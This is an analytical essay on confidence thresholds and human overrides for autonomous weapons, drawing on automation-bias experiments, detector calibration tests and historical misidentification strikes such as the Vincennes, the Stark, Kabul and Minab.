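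One recent test shows that combining sensors does not always improve calibration. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) used visible and thermal cameras to detect drones. The calibration error was 0.082 with the thermal camera alone and 0.057 with the visible camera alone. Two methods of combining them also scored 0.057, and a simpler method scored 0.055. Most of the test images contained a drone, so software that usually reports one with high confidence would look well calibrated.

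Public tests on military vehicles are rare because armies keep most of their images secret. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European research institutes and defence companies, had access to such images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, they tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames recorded in France and Norway. The frames showed people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles including tanks and self-propelled artillery, sometimes behind trees or in snow.

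The best detector scored 29.3 per cent on average precision, a measure that reaches 100 per cent only if the software finds every object and raises no false alarms. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10 per cent on small objects seen from the air.

Those numbers make the technology look worse than it is. The detectors were trained on civilian images, and some scored lower because the boxes they drew around tanks left out the gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial, and an army with its own collection could do much better. But they merged military and civilian vehicles into a single class, so the test measured only whether the detectors could find a vehicle, not whether they could tell an army truck from a farmer's or whether their confidence scores were accurate.

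Software can measure its own uncertainty well when the task is narrow. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that helps aircraft land by locating reference points in camera images. The locations were typically accurate to about a pixel, and the predicted uncertainty matched the actual errors. Engineers know what the system should be looking at and can check exactly where each point is. A weapon that targets one type of radar comes much closer to these conditions than one that targets pickup trucks.

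The best argument for more sensors on the farm road is that they could follow the truck for longer. If another aircraft watched soldiers load the truck at an ammunition depot and tracked it to the bridge, the drone would have evidence of how the enemy was using it. That evidence would help far more than a sharper picture of the cab, but the army would have to be watching the depot already and not lose the truck in traffic.

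### What a block can promise

For a narrow class of targets, an army could promise a fairly precise limit on errors. It might state that when a drone attacks a certain type of radar in tested conditions, no more than 5 per cent of its shots will be at something else. Engineers could support this claim by testing the drone on enough labelled cases, and the drone could hold fire when it left the tested area or its sensors failed. The army would have to repeat the tests when the enemy changed its equipment.

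Images alone could not support the same promise about pickups, because a pickup's appearance does not settle whether it is military. If the designers trained the software on trucks that the army had classified as military, its scores would predict how the army classifies trucks, including the army's mistakes.

The block would still stop some attacks in which dust or distance had lowered the confidence score. But a commander told that the drone fires only at 95 per cent confidence would need to ask what that score measures and where anyone tested the software. If the score measures how closely the truck resembles army trucks photographed on another road, the block gives the farmers inside it little protection.

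## Whether people make better decisions than the block they override

An overridable block is better than an absolute one only if the officer who can lift it is right often enough about when to do so. Researchers have run many studies of how people work with machines, but most tested decisions other than whether to lift a block.

An officer working with the drone can make at least three kinds of mistake. She can accept a target because the software proposed it. She can fail to abort the attack while the drone dives on a farmer's truck. Or she can lift the block and let the drone fire at a truck it should have spared. Researchers have often tested whether people accept a machine's advice, and less often whether they stop a machine in time. No published experiment seems to have measured how well people judge when to lift a machine's block on firing.

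### Accepting a machine's advice

Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested automation bias with a simulated drone. Participants saw eight pictures of places, each for about two-thirds of a second. Half the pictures carried an enemy symbol and half a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random answer, though participants didn't know it was random. Participants, already reminded that mistakes could kill children, then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

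| Result | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Participants changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Their decision on firing went against their first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% of cases | 66.7% of cases |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

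The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they still gave up many correct answers for random ones. Those who changed their answers had been less sure of them. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

The experiment made it unusually tempting to defer to the robot. Once the symbol had disappeared, participants could not check the robot's answer, and nobody told them how often it had been wrong. They were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble how armies identify targets.

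In a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults a task they could check, which was to say whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. The participants came from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, using features such as the shape of the tail. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst.

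Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed an estimated 20 per cent of their answers, those with a moderate amount changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That conclusion is plausible, but a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than tossing a coin. It may be sensible for people that inaccurate to take advice.

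Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

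Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. Some of this may reflect ordinary confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of machines. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training might explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, though they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, and no lives were at stake for either group.

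The results of the two tasks probably differed so much because participants could check an aircraft's tail against a guide but could not recover a symbol that had vanished. If so, an officer who has intercepted the truck driver's call is in a much better position to judge whether the drone is wrong than one who has only the drone's blurred picture.

However, even specialists who can see the evidence themselves can be misled by a machine's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists, and further, from 79.7 to 19.8 per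 cent, among the least experienced.

People may also misjudge how much a machine influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the robot's advice blindly. But people's explanations for agreeing with a machine do not show what they would have decided without it.

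### Lavender

Israel's Lavender software is the best-known case in which officers may have approved a machine's targets too readily. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to their report, the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, yet officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

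The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. However, they make this point only in a footnote and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper.

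The two accounts suggest different remedies. If officers approved names in 20 seconds, they needed more time and evidence. If commanders had knowingly accepted a low level of confidence, more time might have changed little. A block would not have helped in that case either, because the same commanders would probably have set its threshold.

### Failing to abort

An officer supervising an autonomous drone has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and signal the drone to stop before it hits its target. Even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to react, according to Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Recognising the mistake may take much longer.

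*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 article, describes how this could go wrong for a fighter pilot who supervises several armed drones. If the software quickly offers a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that it has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat. The article does not test this claim experimentally, and the West Point study could not test it because its participants always received advice before they had to intervene.

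During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The crews were responsible for the engagements, but established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

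It was unclear what kind of object was approaching and whose side it was on. A recognition block that spared aircraft identified as friendly would not have helped, because the identification system had failed. A confirmation block that relied on the same faulty tracking would have treated the mistaken threat as confirmed. To stop the missiles, it would have needed a separate source of information, such as an up-to-date record of friendly flights.

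### Lifting a hold

The closest laboratory evidence comes from Holbrook's drone experiment. Participants deferred to the robot more often when they thought they had seen an enemy and it said "civilian", in effect advising them not to fire, than when they thought they had seen a civilian and it said "enemy". This fits the worry that officers will leave a block on even when they have good reason to lift it.

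But the participants lost nothing by holding fire, unlike an officer whose platoon is under attack. And because the robot only gave advice, nobody had to take a separate step to release the missile. Kahn and colleagues suggest that future experiments let participants actively override or dismiss a recommendation.

In the meantime, we can calculate how good an officer would need to be. Suppose the block has stopped the drone from firing at 100 trucks, each with an 80 per cent chance of being military, and the army considers a wrongful engagement 19 times as bad as a wrongful hold. Those values correspond to a threshold of 95 per cent. The officer lifts the block for a share *a* of the 80 military trucks and a share *b* of the 20 civilian ones. Her decisions do less harm than leaving the block on if:

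80 × *a* > 19 × 20 × *b*

So *a* has to be more than 4.75 times *b*. If she is equally accurate with both kinds of truck, she has to be right about 83 per cent of the time.

| Officer's accuracy | Military trucks attacked | Civilian trucks attacked | Compared with leaving the block on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | About 62 | About 5 | More harm |
| 90% | 72 | 2 | Less harm |

The West Point cadets averaged 77 per cent in practice rounds without time pressure. This shows that being right most of the time may not be good enough, although identifying aircraft is a different task and the result doesn't show that the cadets would make bad decisions about trucks. The officer would have to reach the required accuracy on the trucks that the software found difficult, and a general record of good judgement would not establish that.

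*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, found that software that pointed out possible targets did not improve people's performance when they were alert. It also found that fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. An army that asks officers how confident they are before letting them lift a block may therefore learn little from a tired officer's answer.

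Armies could test directly whether officers make better decisions than the block. They could show officers recorded cases in which a block stopped a shot at a truck and investigators later established whether the truck was military or civilian. The officers would need the information available at the time, including any intercepted calls, and some realistic pressure. Researchers could then count how many trucks of each kind the officers chose to fire on.

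### When people are certain and wrong

On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings explains that someone aboard an American radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the F-15s did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

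The pilots were uncertain of the helicopters' type and side, and they got both wrong when they identified them by sight. A block linked to a list of permitted flights could have stopped the missiles, but only if someone had entered the helicopters on that list. The people on the radar plane had already failed to pass the same information to each other.

A block using image recognition might also have worked, if its software could tell a Black Hawk from a Hind. Letting the pilots override it would probably have been unsafe, since they believed they had seen the enemy for themselves. Requiring consent from someone with separate information would have been more useful than asking the pilots whether they were sure.

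The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 involved uncertainty about what a car was being used for. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. A US strike team followed a white Toyota for hours and concluded that it was carrying explosives for another attack. The commander of the strike cell approved a missile strike, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

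An Air Force inspector general's review found no violation of the law. It blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes).

As with our pickup truck, the camera could not show what the car was carrying. An absolute confirmation block that required direct evidence of explosives would probably have prevented the strike, but it would also have prevented a strike on a real car bomb whose explosives were hidden. The review found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, so a recognition block might have prevented the strike if the software had spotted the child.

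A block that the commander could override would probably not have stopped the strike. He believed he had information beyond what the camera showed, which is normally the best reason to lift a block. Some of that information was wrong, and hours of watching the car had given the team more chances to interpret innocent behaviour as support for its theory. An army could ask someone who has not followed the car to look for an innocent explanation of its movements, rather than ask the same team for more evidence.

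### False coordinates and Cummings's argument

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American plane dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. According to Cummings, the intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the coordinates, which were wrong partly because of faulty maps, and a flawed review missed the error.

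Senior officials had approved the target, and the people carrying out the strike saw nothing uncertain about the building's identity. A block that checked whether the bombs were heading for the approved coordinates would have let them continue. A block that checked the building's identity could have stopped them only if it had either a correct list of embassies or a camera and software that could recognise this one.

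Cummings uses the Black Hawk and embassy cases to argue that campaigners put too much faith in human control at the moment of attack. A person who releases a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watches its camera under intense time pressure, may have little chance of noticing a mistake. She thinks people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions.

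Cummings therefore proposes two levels of certification. A human decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate, and manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end the legal protection that American arms manufacturers have against claims over battlefield accidents.

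She thought in 2019 that weapons relying on machine learning were far from meeting this standard for moving or unexpected targets. If they ever did, she says, armies would be obliged to use them. Tomahawk cruise missiles already met it for fixed and well-mapped targets, because they can hit a building more accurately than a pilot and go wrong only when people supply the wrong target or information.

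Cummings is right that adding a person to the last few seconds of an attack can achieve very little, and the experiments on automation bias support her. But the mistake in Belgrade was made in the advance decision, which she considers the most meaningful form of control. She accepts that such mistakes happen, but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable.

Relying on decisions made in advance is also a problem when nobody knows what the weapon will find. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that control at the planning stage is largely unhelpful for targets that appear during a mission, especially among civilians. They want human control to act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, keep people accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death.

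Their default rule is that a human must choose each target. They would let software select targets known in advance if a person approved the selection, and let defences such as Israel's Iron Dome fire under the supervision of a person who could abort. They think weapons that loiter or use machine learning to make decisions should have more human control, so a person would have to choose the truck for our drone.

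The fail-safe argument works only if the person can catch the machine's mistakes. They may do so if they have a separate source of information, but probably won't if they see only the software's conclusion. Certification could also test this by measuring how well the drone and its operator perform together. Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not yet know how to predict when image-recognition software will misidentify something, which is a difficulty for her proposal.

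### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school was on land that had been part of a military compound.

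The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. By late September the Pentagon had not released its full report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of the details come from unnamed officials, so they are less certain than a published investigation's findings would be.

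Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry described a series of preventable failures. The order to attack more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours left less time to check them. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but those notes were in a separate system, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. The main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no one from the military teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site before the attack.

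Some staff also relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps prepare targets. Officials said these staff had expected the software to flag outdated or contradictory information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence for the strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in this strike and in one in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding and is not a criminal conviction.

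The Minab strike shows the weakness of a block that relies on the target file. The school's entry in the target database was wrong. If the Tomahawks had carried a block that compared the building with that entry, it could have confirmed a match, and higher confidence in the match would not have protected the children. The strike does not show what happens when an autonomous weapon chooses a target, because people had selected the school's location in advance.

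A block earlier in the process might have helped. The targeting software could have withheld a site from strike planners until someone had checked it against recent images. By 2018, satellite pictures showed a football field and brightly painted structures at the site, so a check had a good chance of revealing the mistake.

The software may already have contained a milder safeguard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three unnamed sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for staff to recheck old intelligence. The sources said that officials repeatedly ignored these alerts for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. Their account is hard to reconcile with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to flag outdated information, although different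 people may have been using different tools.

If CNN's sources are right, this is the closest known case of people overruling a machine's warning about a target. They could continue by ignoring an alert, without getting better information about the school. With an overridable block, someone would have had to take responsibility for proceeding, but under the same deadline that person might have lifted the block for hundreds of sites without looking at any of them. To prevent this, the software could require a recent image of each site and a second person's description of the image before accepting an override.

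## What it costs to hold fire

Checks like these take time, and a block strict enough to catch most mistaken strikes will also stop some justified ones. If the pickup truck is carrying a bomb to a checkpoint and the drone doesn't fire, people may die because of the block. The level of certainty a block should require therefore depends partly on how much harm results from wrongly holding fire.

### The threshold as odds

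On the expected-harm calculation, the drone should fire only when *p*, the probability that the truck is a lawful target, is greater than *E* / (*E* + *H*), where *E* is the harm of a wrongful engagement and *H* that of a wrongful hold. Written as odds, the same condition is:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *E* / *H*

To justify firing, the odds that the truck is a lawful target must exceed the ratio of the harm of hitting the farmers to the harm of letting an army truck escape. If hitting the farmers is nine times as bad, the odds must exceed 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the probability must exceed 99 per cent.

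The worse a wrongful engagement is relative to a wrongful hold, the more certain the drone must be before it fires, but the threshold never reaches 100 per cent. By this weighing, requiring certainty makes sense only if a wrongful engagement is infinitely bad or a wrongful hold is harmless. Someone might refuse to weigh the harms at all, but requiring certainty would forbid nearly every shot, by soldiers as well as drones.

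The formula is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and the software may not be able to estimate *p* reliably for pickup trucks. Readers can still use the formula to work out what someone who proposes a threshold must believe about the two harms.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

People often compare two incidents in the Persian Gulf, 14 months apart, because one ship held fire and the other did not.

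On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known for about an hour that the aircraft was coming and that it was Iraqi, but not that it would attack. According to the US Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraq was practically an ally, and its air force had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, striking 40 ships but never an American warship.

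On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military jets, and flew towards the ship. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. A crewman picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, and labelled the contact an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than five minutes to decide what to do after learning of the possible threat. He shot down the aircraft, which was Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

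If we count only those deaths, *E* is 290 and *H* is 37, so the break-even probability is 290 / 327, or about 89 per cent. A captain who faced the same possible losses should have fired only if the probability that the aircraft was attacking was higher than that.

That figure doesn't account for the possibility that an attack on the Vincennes could have killed more than 37 people, or nobody. It also ignores the risk of starting a wider war and the fact that shooting at an attacking aircraft does not always stop it. The calculation uses the worst outcome of each kind of mistake, but on most days ships in the Gulf held fire on aircraft they were unsure about and nothing happened.

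A captain can also warn an approaching aircraft and prepare the ship's defences without firing at it. Three days before the attack on the Stark, another Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz. Her crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, which confuses incoming missiles. The pilot never turned towards them. On the Stark, six minutes before the first missile hit, an operator asked to send the standard warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait. Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed. The crew had not armed the chaff launchers and had left the ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, switched off.

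The Navy's inquiry concluded that the USS Stark could have defended itself "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The rules of engagement already allowed the crew to act first. A lower threshold for firing would probably not have saved them, because they missed the evidence that they were in danger.

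The attack on the Stark was also a wrongful engagement. In a joint investigation, Iraq maintained that its pilot was sure his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated any vessel as hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that American tracking data placed the frigate 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone. If a block had required the pilot's missiles to confirm that the target was an enemy ship, the 37 sailors might have lived. The Stark, which people cite as an example of the harm of holding fire, is therefore also an example of the harm of firing on poor identification.

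After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait until somebody shot at them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists this history among the things to consider when judging the Vincennes' captain. Endorsing the findings, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the mistaken F-14 label had probably made no difference. He reasoned that without it, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

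Under local guidance, crews labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an aircraft nobody could identify counted as an enemy until somebody showed otherwise. This is the reverse of a confirmation block. The general in charge of US forces in the region thought local instructions had gone too far in treating unidentified aircraft as enemies, and he ordered the guidance corrected.

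A confirmation block that relied directly on the ship's sensors would probably have saved the airliner. The crew told their captain that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing. But the same block might also have prevented the ship from firing on a real attacker. In April of that year, Iranian fighters had threatened American forces without sending any identification signal, and the block could not have confirmed the identity of an F-14 that did the same until it was very close.

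### Whether the deaths count alike

The 89 per cent threshold is based on counting a passenger the captain kills and a sailor he fails to save as equal losses. Haque and others who think killing is worse than letting die would reject that. If each death the captain causes counts ten times as much as one he fails to prevent, *E* becomes 2,900 and the threshold rises to about 99 per cent. If it counts twice as much, the threshold is 94 per cent.

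In the captain's defense, he has special duties to his crew, and such duties are one reason *Deontological Distinction in War* gives the difference little weight. But a duty to protect one's crew is a poor reason to shift a risk onto passengers who had not agreed to it and were threatening nobody.

If a riskier killing is a worse one, as Lazar holds, then *E* depends on *p*. Suppose each percentage point of risk that the victim is innocent makes the killing one per cent worse. The break-even point in the naval example would then rise from about 89 to 90 per cent. The change is small because the risk is already low at that level of certainty. The adjustment would matter much more to someone who wanted to fire when only 30 per cent certain.

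### When holding fire costs most

The harm done by a mistaken strike depends on what else the target could be. A ship's crew who shoot at an empty decoy waste ammunition, but if they shoot at an airliner they may kill hundreds of people. The table applies the formula to five situations. The figures for the last two, which both involve a truck, are invented. In both, the truck would have two farmers in it if it were civilian. If it were military, it would kill six soldiers in a platoon in one situation, and in the other, on the farm road, it would have a one-in-ten chance of causing a single death later.

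| What the target may be | Deaths if firing is wrong | Expected deaths if holding is wrong | Threshold if deaths count alike | Threshold if a death caused counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missile or an empty decoy | 0 | 37 | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| An attacking aircraft or a friendly two-seat jet | 2 | 37 | 5% | 35% |
| An attacking aircraft or an airliner | 290 | 37 | 89% | 99% |
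| A truck speeding towards a platoon, military or civilian | 2 | 6 | 25% | 77% |
| A truck on the farm road, military or civilian | 2 | 0.1 | 95% | 99.5% |

The case for letting a weapon fire on limited evidence is strongest in missile defence. An incoming missile has nobody on board, many people may be in its path, and the defending crew may have only seconds to respond. But the object may be an aircraft, as it was when Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets in 2003. A defensive weapon therefore needs strong evidence that its target is a missile, though it may then need very little evidence that the missile is hostile.

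People make this kind of mistake too. In March 2026, while Iran was attacking Kuwait with aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who said at least one piloted Kuwaiti jet was probably responsible. If they are right, the incident illustrates how hard it becomes to identify aircraft during an attack, but it is not evidence about automated defences.

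Troops under attack are a harder case, because the truck speeding towards the platoon may have a family inside. If all deaths count alike, the drone would be allowed to fire even when the truck is three times as likely to be civilian as military. Most people would find that shocking, and Haque would rule it out because he requires at least a reasonable belief that the target is military. Above that minimum, his standard depends on the threat. Schmitt and Schauss describe his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men are threatening nobody, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before he attacks. If he thinks they are about to attack about three people, he need only be reasonably confident, and if many more lives are at stake, a reasonable belief is enough.

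Holding fire in a planned strike usually means delay, so the risk is losing the target before the officer can try again. If the suspected truck bomb is again 80 per cent likely to be real, with *E* at 20 for the two farmers and *H* at 30 for the people at the checkpoint, the expected harm of firing now is 0.2 × 20, or 4. The expected harm of letting the truck go is 0.8 × 30, or 24. If a second look would settle what the truck is, the expected harm of waiting for it is 24 multiplied by the chance that it comes too late. Looking again is therefore better than firing if that chance is below one in six.

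Even a suspected truck bomb does not always justify an immediate shot. If the truck is still 20 minutes from the checkpoint, there is time for a closer look, though there probably isn't at 200 metres.

### A machine that can afford to wait

A soldier who hesitates may be killed, and fear of that is a common reason for shooting too soon. Arkin thinks a robot can wait because it has no life to lose. In his UNODA chapter, he writes that armies could use robots "in a self-sacrificing manner if needed". He also cites the Vincennes, whose crew seem to have fitted new information to what they already believed. He thinks engineers could build machines without this weakness.

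The point about self-sacrifice is a good one, because using an uncrewed ship removes the crew's lives from *H* in the formula. If the Stark had been uncrewed and sailing alone, the Navy would have lost a frigate but no sailors to the Iraqi missiles. A captain ashore could have demanded near certainty before shooting at anything that might be an airliner.

Drones make a demanding moral standard easier to meet. Haque thinks soldiers must accept as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty about a target. They must then take further precautions, unless these would raise their own risk by substantially more than they lowered the risk to civilians. If they are unwilling to do this, they must hold their fire. That is a lot to ask of a young soldier on foot. An army can instead send a drone low over a truck to identify it, and accept that some drones will be shot down.

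But the argument holds only if nobody else is in danger. If an uncrewed ship is escorting a tanker and all 25 people aboard the tanker would die in an attack, the threshold for firing on a possible airliner is 290 / 315, or 92 per cent. Letting a drone be destroyed doesn't protect the platoon it is covering, and the soldiers may be worse off without it.

Arkin's argument is also weaker in the farm road case than it first appears. The pickup poses no threat to the drone, so self-defence was never the reason for attacking it. A pilot flying a drone from a distant base is as safe as a machine would be, so she can wait just as long. The argument supports taking people out of danger, which remote control already does, more than it supports letting software choose the target.

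### Enemies who know the rule

If a drone never fires on trucks it cannot confirm as military, an enemy has a reason to make his trucks hard to confirm. Critics of such blocks say he will hide among civilians or imitate them, and that he will benefit from doing so.

Enemies would probably try to make themselves hard to identify. Schmitt and Schauss write that weaker armed groups have learned to avoid distinguishing themselves from civilians, and to fight close to them, because this makes targeting harder for an opponent committed to the law. The chairman who reviewed the Vincennes case thought an attacker would probably prefer to fly in a civilian air corridor if it confused the target, and such corridors covered more than half of the Gulf.

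Both examples, however, concern human opponents. Enemies were exploiting the rule that soldiers may not shoot civilians long before anyone proposed a block in software. To remove the incentive entirely, an army would have to attack people whether or not they looked like civilians.

Suppose 190 civilian pickups use the valley's roads each day, and the enemy sends 10 more loaded with ammunition. If nothing distinguishes them, each pickup has a 5 per cent chance of being military. A drone that holds fire lets all 10 loads through, while one that attacks every pickup stops them but destroys 19 civilian trucks for each military one. The enemy would have to send 760 loaded pickups a day before a random pickup on these roads had even an 80 per cent chance of being military. A careful human pilot with the same information would also spare these trucks, so the block isn't malfunctioning when it does.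 An army that wants to stop the ammunition needs other evidence, for example from watching where the trucks are loaded.

A block may still be easier to exploit than a soldier's judgement. Guards fooled by a disguise at one checkpoint can warn the next, but drones with identical software will all make the same mistake until somebody updates the software. Although an army can keep the exact threshold secret, an enemy can learn something about it from which trucks come back. This matters most for an absolute block, because an officer who discovers the trick cannot respond to it during the operation. If the block can be overridden, she can respond as long as she can tell the disguised trucks from the others.

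Looser rules encourage an enemy to try to provoke the army into killing civilians or its own allies, a tactic Senator Gallego warned about.

Human forces have worked under comparable restrictions. Schmitt and Schauss quote an official American history of the 1991 Gulf War, according to which pilots could not release a weapon unless they had positively identified the target. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American ground troops needed a "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. The coalition still drove Iraq out of Kuwait within weeks under the 1991 rule, but its pilots controlled the sky and could go home and come back. The later wars went much worse, but they differed from the Gulf War in so many ways that we can't blame the identification rule alone.

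The Stark is weak evidence that strict rules get sailors killed, because the ship's rules were not strict. The Naval Institute's account suggests that commanders' emphasis on avoiding a rash mistake may have made the crew slow to react, which could happen whatever the written rules allow. But the crew of the Coontz, in the same waters and under the same command, prepared to defend themselves but did not fire. A better test would compare similar units before and after a change in the rules, counting their own casualties, enemy attacks, and the civilians they killed.

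### Different thresholds for different targets

Much of the case against blocks is an objection to using the same confidence threshold for every target. A 95 per cent threshold makes sense on the farm road, but a missile could sink a ship whose defences had to meet that threshold before firing. One answer is to set different thresholds for different kinds of target, perhaps a lower one for objects and a higher one for people.

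The law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed something like this for human attackers. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, he borrows the levels of proof that American courts use to judge searches and arrests:

| Target | Level of proof Corn suggests |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects that civilians normally use | Probable cause |
| Civilians suspected of taking a direct part in the fighting | More likely than not |
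| Unconventional targets away from active fighting | Close to "clear and convincing" proof |

The ranking makes sense for empty objects but not for our truck, which counts as an object that civilians normally use. Probable cause is a lower standard than "more likely than not", so two farmers would have less protection inside their pickup than walking beside it. It would be better to divide targets by whether people are likely to be in or near them. A radar on an empty hill or an incoming missile could then have a low threshold, and any vehicle with a driver would have the same threshold as a person on foot.

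The weapon also has to classify the target correctly first. If it mistakes a jet for a missile, it applies the low threshold for missiles to the jet. A designer would therefore need a demanding test to establish that nobody is aboard and an easier one to establish that the object is hostile.

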